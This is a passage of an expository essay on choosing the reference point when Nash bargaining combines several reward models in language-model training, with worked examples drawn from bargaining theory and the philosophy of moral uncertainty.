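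Some changes of reference point don't change the solution, though. M is the Nash solution whenever the second party's gain at M is between half and three times the first party's. These limits come from the slopes of the frontier. Between M and A, the second party loses three units for each unit the first party gains, and between M and B, the first party loses two units for each unit the second gains. With the reference point at (0, 0), the gains at M are 0.8 and 0.6, which are within the limits. With it at (0.5, 0.5), they are 0.3 and 0.1, which are outside the limits, so the solution moves towards B. Only the ratio of the gains matters, so moving the reference point from (0, 0) straight towards M, for example to (0.4, 0.3), leaves the solution at M.

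M is this stable because it is a sharp corner of the frontier. If only A, B and their mixtures were available, the frontier would be a straight line, and each increase of 0.1 in the first party's reference value would raise its final value by 0.05 until the solution reached the end of the line.

### Each party's worst outcome

In 1979, Kaneko and Nakamura developed a theory in which everyone agrees on the worst possible outcome, and society ranks lotteries by the product of people's gains over it. *Belief-weighted Nash aggregation of Savage preferences* (Sprumont, 2018) does not require this agreement, and gives each person's own worst outcome a score of zero. In the example, the first party's worst outcome is B and the second party's is A. The reference point is therefore (0, 0), but no mixture of the three policies gives both parties a score of zero.

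Sprumont recommends this reference point for cases where the worst outcome is easier to identify than the best. Suppose researchers are looking for treatments for two diseases, and each of two patients has one of them. The worst outcome for each patient is no treatment at all. The best depends on whether an excellent treatment is possible, which may be hard to find out. Relative utilitarianism, which rescales each person's scores to run from 0 to 1 and then adds them, needs this information. If excellent treatments are possible for both diseases, a good treatment for either disease alone has a total of 0.5. If a good treatment is the best that anyone can do for the second disease, its score rises to 1, and it now beats a good treatment for the first. The product ranks the two options equally in both cases. (Here the tie is trivial, since one patient always gets nothing and both products are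 zero, but the product's other rankings don't depend on the best outcomes either.)

Some rewards have an obvious worst outcome, such as a program that passes none of its tests, but a learned reward model does not. To find its lowest score, a developer would have to train a policy to respond as badly as possible, and longer training might always produce a lower one.

Using the worst outcome also gives influence to options that nobody would choose. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, study people who are unsure which moral theory is right. The theories take the place of the parties, and the person's confidence in each theory is its exponent. In one of their examples, a grant-maker is torn between a theory that counts the welfare of all sentient animals and one that counts only humans. The four applications have these values under the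 two theories:

| Application | All animals count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease, with some harm to animals | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals to study migraine | −50 | 0 |

Suppose the grant-maker finds the theories equally likely. Without the rat experiment, the worst values are (10, 0), and the Nash solution is to eradicate the disease, with a product of 5 × 9 = 45. With the rat experiment, the worst values are (−50, 0), and the Nash solution is cash, with a product of 60 × 10 = 600, compared with 65 × 9 = 585 for eradication. Neither theory ranks the rat experiment above any other application, yet including it changes the Nash solution.

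Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see this as a reason to use the worst values on the frontier instead of the worst values overall. The rat experiment is not on the frontier, so it would no longer matter. But the frontier can contain extreme options too. Suppose a developer with policies A, M and B finds another worth (1.01, −5), which is slightly better for the first party and terrible for the second. It is on the frontier because no other policy gives the first party as much. The second party's worst value falls from 0 to −5, and the Nash solution moves from M to A, so the second party loses everything it had gained.

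### The starting model's values

The starting model's values are much easier to find. A developer runs the model on a sample of prompts and averages each reward. Any constant in a reward model's scores cancels, as explained earlier. The starting model is an available policy, so its values are always attainable. The Nash solution also offers an easily understood guarantee that no party ends up worse off than before training.

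The weakness is that the result preserves any imbalance in the starting model. Starting from (0.7, 0.1), the second party gains three times as much as the first but still ends up with 0.5 against 0.83. Such a lead may come only from the order of training. A developer who trains on safety first and then bargains between safety and helpfulness will get a safer model than one who starts with helpfulness, even if both can choose from the same policies. Whether a party deserves to keep such a lead is a moral question, so it can't be settled mathematically.

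A party may also try to influence the starting model. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* points out that bargainers have a reason to improve their fallback before talks begin. In the example, if the second party got the starting model changed from (0.7, 0.1) to (0.7, 0.3), the Nash solution would move to M and that party's final value would rise from 0.5 to 0.6.

### A lottery over the parties' favourites

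Another reference point is what each party could expect if one party were picked at random and given its favourite policy. Economists call this procedure a *random dictator*. In the example, if A and B are equally likely to be picked, the reference point is (0.5, 0.5). Greaves, in *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, uses this reference point for moral theories, with each theory's chance of being picked equal to the person's confidence in it.

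The lottery doesn't depend on the worst options or on where training started, and it is always attainable. It also treats the parties alike in a way that is easy to explain, since each has the same chance of getting its favourite policy. However, the developer has to find each party's favourite policy, which takes one training run per reward. As with Kalai and Smorodinsky's ideal point, the highest-scoring policy may exploit the reward model's errors.

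Ties and near-ties are another problem. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that the lottery isn't well defined if a party has several favourites that the others value differently. For a near-tie, suppose a new policy G is worth (0.999, 0.4), so the first party finds it almost as good as A. As long as A is its favourite, the reference point is (0.5, 0.5) and the Nash solution is (0.75, 0.625). But an error of about 0.001 in reward 1 could put G ahead of A, which would move the reference point to about (0.5, 0.7) and the solution to about (0.55, 0.725). The first party would lose more than a quarter of its value. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model reduces this problem, because the best policy under the penalty splits its probability between responses with nearly equal scores instead of giving it all to one.

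If there are only two options, and each party prefers a different one, the Nash solution is the lottery itself, since nothing is better for both parties. Greaves gives the example of someone who is 90 per cent confident that eating meat is permissible and slightly preferable, and 10 per cent confident that it is seriously wrong. Under Nash's rule, this person should eat meat with a probability of 90 per cent, however serious the wrong would be. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that, for any two options of this kind, using the worst outcomes as the reference point gives the same answer.

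The lottery works better when it covers many decisions at once. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe someone who thinks a utilitarian theory and common-sense morality are equally likely to be right. This person must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and also whether to donate to preventing human extinction or to helping local homeless people. The donation matters more under the utilitarian theory, while the decision about killing matters more under common-sense morality.

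| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent extinction | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Help homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

If the person treats the choices separately, the theories disagree on each, so Nash's rule selects a coin toss for each, which gives (0, 0) on average. If the person considers both choices together, the lottery over favourites is also worth (0, 0), but both theories do better if the person lets two die and prevents extinction, which gives each theory 9. A developer who sets a new reference point for each prompt could miss the same kind of trade, in which each party concedes on the prompts it cares less about.

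### Competition between the rewards

To get a reference point, Foglia and colleagues divide a model's parameters into blocks, one for each objective. They train each block to improve its own objective, whatever the effect on the others, until changing any one block alone would barely improve its objective. The result is an approximate Nash equilibrium, which is often bad for all the objectives. They use the objectives' values there as the reference point and train the whole model on a smoothed Nash product of the gains.

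This is close to the original meaning of a disagreement point, since it estimates what would happen without cooperation. The equilibrium also doesn't depend on units. Multiplying an objective by ten doesn't alter which changes improve it. (The practical stopping rule does depend on them, because it waits until the gradients fall below a fixed size, and multiplying an objective by ten makes its gradient ten times as long.)

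Foglia and colleagues tested the method on an equation from fluid dynamics. They used three small networks, each mainly covering a third of the space, and the objectives were to reduce the error in each third. Competition lasted an average of about 36 of the 500 training steps, and bargaining took up the rest. Over ten runs, the total error averaged 1.15, compared with 1.22 for the best other method, but this difference is smaller than the typical variation between runs.

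With smaller step sizes, their lead was much larger, at 1.33 against 2.09 in one case. But the competitive phase always used a large step size of 0.1, while the rivals had to use small steps throughout, so that comparison doesn't show that the reference point helped. The experiments also didn't include a bargaining phase with a different reference point. In a single run, stopping the competition earlier or later made little difference to the total error. This suggests the method is stable, but changing the reference point would mainly affect how the error is divided among the three regions.

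It is hard to decide which of a language model's parameters belong to which reward. The networks in this experiment had a natural division, but in a language model the same parameters affect helpfulness, safety and style. Dividing the parameters differently could lead to a different equilibrium and so to a different compromise.

### A minimum standard

A developer can also directly choose the least acceptable result on each reward. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention "doing nothing" as one possibility that doesn't depend on the available options. For a language model, this could mean declining to answer, and Wang and colleagues used refusals as some of their reference responses. Such a standard needs no extra training runs, but someone has to justify it, and with a learned reward model a sample response is easier to justify than a number.

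Using a minimum standard as a reference value rules out policies below it and also affects which of the remaining policies is chosen. Suppose reward 2 measures safety, and the developer requires a score of at least 0.7. If 0.7 is also the reference value, the reference point is (0, 0.7), and the Nash solution is (0.3, 0.85). The policy is much safer than the developer required, but the first party gets only 0.3. The product counts only safety above 0.7, so small gains just above that level increase it by a large proportion. If the developer instead measures gains from (0, 0) and separately excludes policies below 0.7, the solution is (0.6, 0.7), which gives the first party twice as much. A developer who only wants a safety floor is therefore better off adding a constraint without changing the reference point.

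### The zero of a rating scale

Many papers multiply raw scores without discussing or subtracting a reference point, so the reference point is the zero of whatever scale they use. For example, *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) studies agents with different preferences that learn which options are best by trying them. It defines the best lottery over the options as the one with the largest product of the agents' average rewards. Similarly, *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) trains policies for groups of 12 and 100 users and uses the geometric mean of the users' satisfaction as one measure of success.

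As with OpenAI's safety ratings, where the scale puts zero can decide the result, though few people who design a rating form would expect it to. Suppose two users rate one response 5 and 1, and another 2 and 2, on a scale from 1 to 5. The first response has the higher product, 5 against 4. If the same scale ran from 0 to 4, the ratings would be 4 and 0 for the first response and 1 and 1 for the second, and the second would have the higher product, 1 against 0.

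The choice of reference point doesn't always matter. In *To Go Far, Go Together*, the proposed method had the highest geometric mean in all 16 settings and the highest minimum satisfaction in 15 of them. Adding the same constant to everyone's scores can't change which method has the highest minimum, so its result for the worst-off user doesn't depend on the reference point.

### When the reference point is too high

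If the reference point is the starting model, the random dictator or the result of competition, at least one policy always meets it, because each of these is itself a policy. Each party's worst outcome can also always be met, because no policy falls below it. Standards that people set separately for each reward may be impossible to meet together. *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) gives the formal condition, which bargaining theory assumes but a developer has to check: at least one feasible outcome must give every party its reference value or more.

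Suppose the reference point is (0.9, 0.7). Both parties fall below it at M, but two losses multiply to a positive number, so M has a product of 0.01. A coin toss between A and B is worse than M for both parties, yet it has a higher product, 0.08. Taking logarithms prevents this but leaves nothing to maximise, since negative numbers have no real logarithm.

Programmers often deal with this by *clipping*, which replaces any gain below some small number with that number. This can undo the protection the product was meant to provide, because once a party's gain is below that number, making the party even worse off no longer lowers the product. Suppose the reference point is the attainable (0.5, 0.5) and the code clips gains at 0.1. The proper Nash solution has gains of 0.25 and 0.125, so its product is about 0.03. A gives the first party a gain of 0.5 and the second a loss of 0.5, but clipping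 turns the loss into a gain of 0.1, so A's product is 0.05. A and B now have higher products than every compromise.

Adding a constant to every gain avoids sudden changes like this, but it lowers every reference value by the same amount, so the size of the constant affects the compromise. Suppose the developer chooses (0.7, 0.7), which is slightly out of reach.

| Constant added to each gain | Actual reference point | Nash solution |
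|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | (0.65, 0.65) | (0.675, 0.6625) |
| 0.2 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.75, 0.625) |
| 0.7 | (0, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) |

A setting that looks like a technical detail moves the first party's value from 0.675 to 0.8.

The softplus function of Foglia and colleagues also allows negative gains. Far below the reference point, the logarithm of the softplus is almost a straight line, so every reward has nearly the same weight and training comes close to maximizing a plain sum of the rewards. But they also add a small constant before taking the logarithm. If this constant were 0.001, a reward's weight would fall from about 2.9 at a gain of −1 to about 0.05 at a gain of −2, so the party furthest behind would get the least help.

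### When the reference point is too low

A very low reference point keeps every gain positive, but it also adds a large constant to each gain. As we saw with the arbitrary constants in reward models' scores, the larger the constants, the more closely a product ranks options as a weighted sum would. If both rewards get the same constant, the weights are equal and the ranking again depends on the arbitrary units, as it did with the shared constant of Zhong and colleagues. The table gives the products after a developer adds 5 to both scores, whatever their units.

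| Units | A | M | B | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 | 32.48 | 30 | M |
| Reward 1 times 10 | 75 | 72.8 | 30 | A |
| Reward 2 times 10 | 30 | 63.8 | 75 | B |

No mixture does better than the best policy in each row. Using real worst outcomes avoids this dependence on units, because their scores change along with the units. But if those outcomes are terrible, multiplying the rewards still does little to favor balanced policies. All the policies worth considering are about equally far above the worst outcome, so the product behaves nearly like a weighted sum in which each reward's weight is 1 divided by its distance from its worst value. With worst values of (−5, −50), for example, reward 1 has about ten times the weight of reward 2, and the best policy is A. These weights depend on how bad the worst responses are, which is a poor guide to how much the parties care about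 the differences between A, M and B.

### Deriving the reference point from axioms

A few economists have tried to derive the reference point instead of choosing it. Sprumont's main condition is that adding an outcome everyone finds at least as good as their previous worst outcome shouldn't change the ranking of existing options. Such an addition can change a person's best outcome but not their worst. Together with continuity and a weak form of efficiency, this condition implies that options are ranked by the product of people's gains over their worst outcomes, with exponents that may depend on people's beliefs about what is likely to happen.

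The opposite condition suits cases where the best outcomes are easy to identify and the worst are not. It requires the ranking to stay the same when a new outcome gives no party more than its previous best. Together with equal treatment and weak efficiency, it leads to a rule that multiplies the parties' shortfalls from their best outcomes and ranks outcomes with smaller products higher.

The two rules treat randomisation in opposite ways. Measured from the worst outcomes, A and B both have a product of 0, and a coin toss between them has a product of 0.25, so the coin toss is better than either. Measured from the best outcomes, A's shortfalls are 0 and 1 and B's are 1 and 0, so both products are 0. Smaller products are better under this rule, so the coin toss, with shortfalls of 0.5 and 0.5 and a product of 0.25, is worse than either. M has a product of 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, so it is also worse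 than A and B. If one party gets everything it wants, its shortfall is 0, and so is the product, however large the other party's shortfall is. Multiplying losses measured from the best outcomes is therefore unsuitable for a developer who wants a compromise, even if the best outcomes are easier to find than the worst ones.

Vartiainen's (2007) *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome* is about situations where nobody knows what will happen without an agreement. For example, if two roommates in the only flat in town can't agree on rules about cleaning and music, they will still have to live together somehow, but we can't tell from the theory how. A developer may be in a similar position, because some policy will go into use even if the groups it serves can't agree on one. The paper doesn't require the reference point to be the best or worst outcome for anyone.

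Vartiainen's rule chooses the solution and the reference point together. It looks at all pairs of feasible outcomes, s and r, in which r is worse for both parties, and picks the pair that maximises

(s₁ − r₁)(s₂ − r₂).

The reference point is (0.6, 0.4), the expected rewards of a policy that acts as A three times out of five and as B otherwise. If A, M, B and their mixtures are the only feasible policies, the solution is M. It gives both parties 0.2 more than the reference point, so the product of their gains is 0.04, and no other feasible policy gives a larger product.

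The rule follows from Nash's four axioms, rewritten to apply to pairs, and the proof uses Nash's argument at both the solution and the reference point. We first shift and rescale the scores so that the solution is at (1, 1) and the reference point at (−1, −1). Since this pair has the largest product, every feasible outcome lies between the line through (1, 1) where the two scores add up to 2 and the parallel line through (−1, −1) where they add up to −2. We can therefore enclose the feasible set in a tilted rectangle that looks the same when the parties swap places. For this rectangle, the axioms select (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Both points are in the feasible set, so by the independence axiom the same pair is selected for the original problem.

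Nash's axioms contradict one another without a reference point. Vartiainen avoids the contradiction by weakening independence. When some outcomes are removed, the solution has to stay the same only if both it and its reference point are still available. The rule also doesn't apply to the earlier case that produced the contradiction, where A, B and their mixtures are the only options, because none of those outcomes is better than another for both parties.

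Other axioms lead to other pairs of solution and reference point. Vartiainen shows that without the independence axiom, a version of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also qualifies. This version uses the line from the point that combines the parties' worst values to the point that combines their best. The last feasible outcome on the line is the solution, and the first is the reference point. In the example, the solution is (0.67, 0.67) and the reference point is (0.5, 0.5).

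Vartiainen's rule covers only two parties. Bad policies can also affect it, just as they affect a reference point based on the worst outcomes. If a policy worth (−5, 0) becomes available, it becomes the reference point, and the solution moves from M to B. The developer doesn't have to choose a reference point but still has to decide which bad policies count as feasible, and that decision can change the outcome just as much.

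## Should a fair compromise depend on what each side could fall back on?

Suppose two parties can divide 100 points in any way they like. If neither gets anything without an agreement, Nash's rule gives them 50 each. If the first party would get 60 without an agreement and the second would still get nothing, the rule gives the first party 80 and the second 20. It splits only the 40 points above the fallback equally, so the first party keeps its 60-point lead.

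This is reasonable as a prediction, since a party that can walk away with 60 won't accept 50. It is less convincing as an account of fairness, because the fallback may come from luck or from the power to hurt the other side. Suppose the first party can also make the second party lose 20 points if talks break down. The first party's share then rises from 80 to 90, although it has contributed only a threat. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls denied that "to each according to his threat advantage" is a conception of justice, and Barry's *Theories of Justice* has a section on what is wrong with threat advantage.

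The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule has the same problem. Its result also depends on the best outcome each party could hope for, an idea that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt trace to a 1957 book by Luce and Raiffa. But the best outcomes here are 100 and 40, so the rule still gives the parties 80 and 20.

Someone who uses either rule to judge fairness can replace the threat with a moral baseline. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that bargaining between moral theories is only a metaphor, and there may be no fact about what would happen if the talks failed. They therefore look for a reference point that leads to sensible choices. A developer combining reward models has the same freedom, because reward models don't actually bargain either. But the baseline then determines much of what counts as fair. If both parties have an equal claim to the 100 points and the baseline gives each of them 50, there is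 nothing left to bargain over.

### Cautious parties get less

In the pie example, the person who valued a share by its square root got a third of the pie instead of half. More generally, if one person values a share y at yᵃ and the other values pie in proportion to its size, Nash's rule gives the first person a/(1 + a) of the pie, which is a fifth when a = 1/4. People with little to spare often have good reason to avoid risks, so the rule may give the smallest shares to the people in greatest need.

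In the rule's defence, the square root describes what this person would accept. They value a coin toss for the whole pie at only a quarter of the pie, so they prefer a certain third to the toss. The other person values the toss at half the pie and gets two thirds. If the coin toss is the reference point, the cautious person's share rises to 37 per cent. Maximising the sum of the two values in these units would give the cautious person only a quarter.

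This defence explains why both people would agree to the split, but not why the cautious one deserves less. An arbitrator dividing food between two hungry people has no obvious reason to give less to the one who dislikes gambling. The defence is even weaker for reward models, because their scores don't usually come from choices between lotteries.

### Trivial and grave preferences

A rule that doesn't depend on units also doesn't depend on how much one party cares compared with another. Suppose a medical question has two possible responses. One group slightly prefers the first for its style, while another group needs the second because it contains a vital warning. If the groups have equal exponents and the reference point is each group's worst outcome, Nash's rule gives each response a probability of one half.

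The natural reply is that anyone who can compare the strength of the two preferences should use that information, for example by adding the scores in common units. The product is for cases where nobody can make the comparison. Mariotti, in *Fair Bargains*, gives a precise argument for using it there. If an arbitrator knows that one neighbour would gain twice as much from playing the trumpet as another would from playing the drums, the arbitrator should take this into account when deciding how much each may play. But arbitrators rarely know such things. Mariotti assumes that these comparisons have true answers even if nobody can discover them, and asks which rule would never turn out to be unjust if the answers became known.

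Under Patrick Suppes and Amartya Sen's test of injustice, an outcome fails if some other feasible outcome would be better for both parties, either as it stands or after the parties swap places. For example, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution for A, M and B is (0.67, 0.67). Suppose that a point on reward 2 is worth 1.15 points on reward 1. In comparable units, this solution then gives the parties 0.67 and 0.77, while M gives them 0.80 and 0.69. The better-off party gets more under M (0.80 rather than 0.77), and so does the worse-off party (0.69 rather than 0.67), so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution fails the test.

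The Nash solution always passes this test because it has the largest product. Any outcome that was better for both parties after a swap would have a larger one, since the order of the factors doesn't matter. Changing the units multiplies every product by the same number, so the result holds whatever the true exchange rate is. Mariotti proves that no other rule that is independent of the units always passes. The proof doesn't need the independence axiom, which helps because the game theorist Ken Binmore had argued that Nash's axioms make no sense as criteria for fair arbitration. Mariotti agrees with Binmore about the axioms but defends the solution.

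The argument doesn't resolve the complaint about unequal fallbacks, because Mariotti applies the test to gains over the reference point. The division into 80 and 20 passes, since each party gains 20. A developer may also have partial knowledge of the exchange rate, being certain that a medical warning matters more than style but having no idea how many points of style it is worth. The product doesn't reflect this knowledge unless the developer includes it, for example through a larger exponent.

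### Duplicate objectives

Suppose two reward models have values that always add to 1, and the reference point is (0, 0). Nash's rule gives each a value of 1/2. If the developer adds a second copy of the first model, the product becomes V₁ × V₁ × V₂, and the first model's value rises to 2/3. With nine copies in total, it would be 0.9.

Few developers would include an exact copy on purpose, but a list of objectives such as "helpful", "follows instructions" and "answers the question" may count much the same quality three times, so choosing the list also means choosing weights. A sum is even more sensitive to copies in this example. With one copy of each model, every policy has the same total, but with a second copy of the first model, the policy that model scores highest has the highest total.

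As with groups that split in two, exponents can correct for this if the original's exponent is divided among the copies. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt rely on this for moral theories, where each exponent is the person's *credence*, or degree of confidence, in the theory. Having 50 per cent credence in one theory then gives the same result as having 25 per cent in each of two identical versions. Credences add up to 100 per cent, but the exponents for a list of reward models have no natural total to divide. Near-copies are also harder to recognise than exact ones.

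### Bargaining between moral theories

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that a person torn between moral theories should imagine a parliament. Each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it, and the delegates bargain and vote. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leave out the voting and model the bargaining with the Nash product, using credences as exponents and allowing lotteries over the options.

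Greaves and Cotton-Barratt compare the bargaining approach with the most popular approach, *maximising expected choiceworthiness*. This multiplies each theory's score for an option by the person's credence in that theory, then adds the results. Like a weighted sum of rewards, it needs an exchange rate between the theories' scores. One version sets the rate by rescaling the scores so that every theory's scores have the same spread over the available options. They treat this version as the bargaining approach's main rival.

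The two approaches often agree. Suppose three options have scores of (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1), and the reference point is (0, 0). Both Nash's rule and the rescaled sum choose the compromise if the credence in the first theory is from 30 to 70 per cent. They can also fail in the same way. If we rescale both theories' scores in the grant-making example to run from 0 to 1 and add them, the pointless rat experiment changes the choice from eradicating a disease to giving cash, just as it did for Nash's rule with the worst outcomes as the reference point. Considering only options on the frontier prevents this in both approaches.

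Multiplying scores favours compromise more strongly than adding them. Suppose two theories have equal credence. One option has an expected score of 1.5 on both, and another has 2 on the first and 1 on the second. The sums are equal, but with a reference point of (0, 0) the products are 2.25 and 2. This seems to suit donors who split their money between, say, a charity for poor people and one for animals because they can't decide which matters more. But if each theory's score rises in proportion to the money its charity gets, a fair coin toss that gives everything to one charity has the same product as an even split. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy with the coin toss, so they count this against the bargaining approach.

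Another test concerns *fanaticism*, in which a theory that the person thinks is almost certainly false determines what they should do because the stakes would be enormous if it were true. In their example, someone is almost sure that insects can't feel anything, but devotes nearly all their time and money to insect suffering because about 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. Maximising expected choiceworthiness can recommend this. Suppose instead that the person uses Nash's rule, has 1 per cent credence in the insect theory, and can only help insects or follow common sense. If the reference point is each theory's worst outcome, the rule recommends helping insects with a probability of 1 per cent.

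However, this protection depends on the reference point. Suppose each theory gives its preferred option a score of 1 and the other option 0, but the reference value is −200 for common sense and 0 for the insect theory. Common sense gains at least 200 from either option, so choosing its preferred option adds at most half a per cent to its gain. The insect theory gains nothing unless there is some chance of helping insects. Nash's rule then recommends helping insects for certain, despite the person's 99 per cent credence in common sense. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leave open whether fanaticism is a mistake.

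Greaves also mentions an unsolved problem with theories on which all outcomes are equally good. No option produces a gain under such a theory, so every option has a product of zero, and the rule gives almost no guidance even when credence in the theory is tiny.

### One choice at a time or all at once

The most serious problem that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise is that the answer depends on how many choices the person considers together. In their earlier example about killing and donating, bargaining over each choice separately led to two coin tosses, while bargaining over both together led the person to let two die and prevent extinction.

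They call this the *problem of small worlds*. The only non-arbitrary description of a decision would cover every choice the person will ever face, which is unworkable. A practical rule should therefore give roughly the same answer for a small part of the problem as for the whole, but Nash's rule doesn't.

A sum with a fixed exchange rate has no such difficulty if each theory's scores for the two choices add up, as they do here. Letting two die lowers the utilitarian theory's score by 1 point and raises common-sense morality's by 19, whatever the person does about the donation. But rescaling the scores separately for each choice brings the problem back. In each choice, a theory's preferred option would score 1 and the other 0, so both choices would be ties.

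In a 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was worse than at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness. In the version published in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* in 2024, they considered it an open question whether bargaining or the rescaled sum was better.

### A moral marketplace

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) defend bargaining more confidently in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, published in *Ergo*. They start from the intuition that a donor with 60 per cent credence in one theory and 40 per cent in another should divide the money in those proportions. In their model, each theory owns a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in it, and can spend this share as it likes or make a deal with the other theories. The reference point is the outcome if they make no deals. It represents what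 each theory is entitled to, which is one way of using a moral baseline instead of a threat. The Nash product has equal exponents because the shares already reflect the credences.

For example, a donor is equally torn between a theory that favours creating more people and one that opposes it. Without a deal, half the money would go to fertility treatment and half to contraception, and the effects would cancel out. Both theories also see some value in bed nets that protect children from malaria. If f, c and m are the fractions of the money spent on fertility, contraception and malaria, the theories' scores are

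10f − 10c + 3m and −10f + 10c + 3m.

Without a deal, both scores are 0. Spending everything on bed nets gives each theory a score of 3, for a product of 9, which is the largest possible. Each theory gives up its favourite project because the other does the same.

Some resources can't be divided, so the model also allows a lottery in which the chance of acting on each theory equals the person's credence in it. Suppose a quarry is flooding, with 10 giraffes in one shaft and 20 canaries in another. The person can save all the animals in one shaft, but those in the other will then die. Doing nothing saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries. One theory values all the animals equally, and the other values a canary at a quarter of a giraffe. If the theories have equal credence, a lottery over their favourite options has an expected score of 15 under the first and 7.5 under the second. Doing nothing scores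 18 and 9, which is better under both theories, so the bargain is to do nothing.

Sometimes no deal is possible. Suppose a person has 10 per cent credence in a theory that requires pushing a man in front of a trolley to save two others, and 90 per cent in one that forbids it. The lottery gives a 10 per cent chance of pushing him. Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree about this, with one finding it plausible and another finding it "wildly unattractive". As an alternative, they suggest always taking the option the lottery is most likely to select. This avoids leaving the killing to chance, but when there are only two options and no deal is possible, the theory with more credence always wins, however serious the other theory's objection.

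An earlier version of the defence, *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022), looks for deals over time instead. If eating meat is seriously wrong according to one theory and barely matters according to the other, the second could give way at dinner in return for something later, such as more time for charity work. Plant also admits a difficulty with bargaining. Someone with 40 per cent credence in one theory and 60 per cent in another might expect further study to bring both to 50 per cent. The second theory would then oppose the study because it would lose resources, even though the person would be better informed.

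Deals over time between theories involve several choices at once, which raises the problem of small worlds again. Plant replies that planning a life is complicated even for someone with no moral doubts. Kaczmarek and colleagues limit how much to consider at once by defining a person's options as the plans that person is able to decide on now. Nobody can decide on a complete plan for the rest of their life, but almost anyone can make the choice about trading off lives and the choice about the donation together. Bargaining should therefore cover both choices, which leads to letting two die and preventing extinction. The rule still needs an exact account of what a person is able to decide, which Kaczmarek and colleagues leave to others.

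### Bargaining prompt by prompt

A developer who combines rewards separately for each prompt faces the same problem. Suppose two prompts are equally common, and each has two possible responses, P and Q. The table shows how much each party gains from each response, measured from that party's worst outcome on that prompt.

| | Gains from P | Gains from Q |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt | (1, 0) | (0, 9) |
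| Second prompt | (9, 0) | (0, 1) |

If the developer applies Nash's rule to each prompt separately, the policy tosses a coin between P and Q on both prompts, and each party gains 2.5 on average. If the developer averages the gains over both prompts before multiplying, the best policy gives Q on the first prompt and P on the second, and each party gains 4.5. Standardising each reward separately for each prompt and then adding doesn't produce this trade either, because it makes the gaps of 1 and 9 the same size.

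Kaczmarek and colleagues' reply works better here than for a human life. Training produces a single policy for all prompts, so a developer can choose the responses to both of these prompts at once. Under their rule, the bargain should cover the whole distribution of prompts, which favours the product of averages.

The problem with indifferent theories also applies to rewards. If every response to a prompt gets the same score on one reward, and that score is the reference value, every response has a Nash product of zero. A developer who multiplies prompt by prompt has to leave that reward out for that prompt. The product of averages avoids this as long as the reward distinguishes between responses to some other prompt.

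But trades between prompts are only as reliable as the scores they are based on. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt assume that a moral theory specifies how much more one choice matters than another. A reward model learned from comparisons may show a gap of 9 on one prompt and 1 on another merely because people chose more consistently on the first. Each party must also be able to make up a loss on one prompt with a gain on another. This is possible for a moral theory, which evaluates the person's choices as a whole, but not for different people who each send one prompt.
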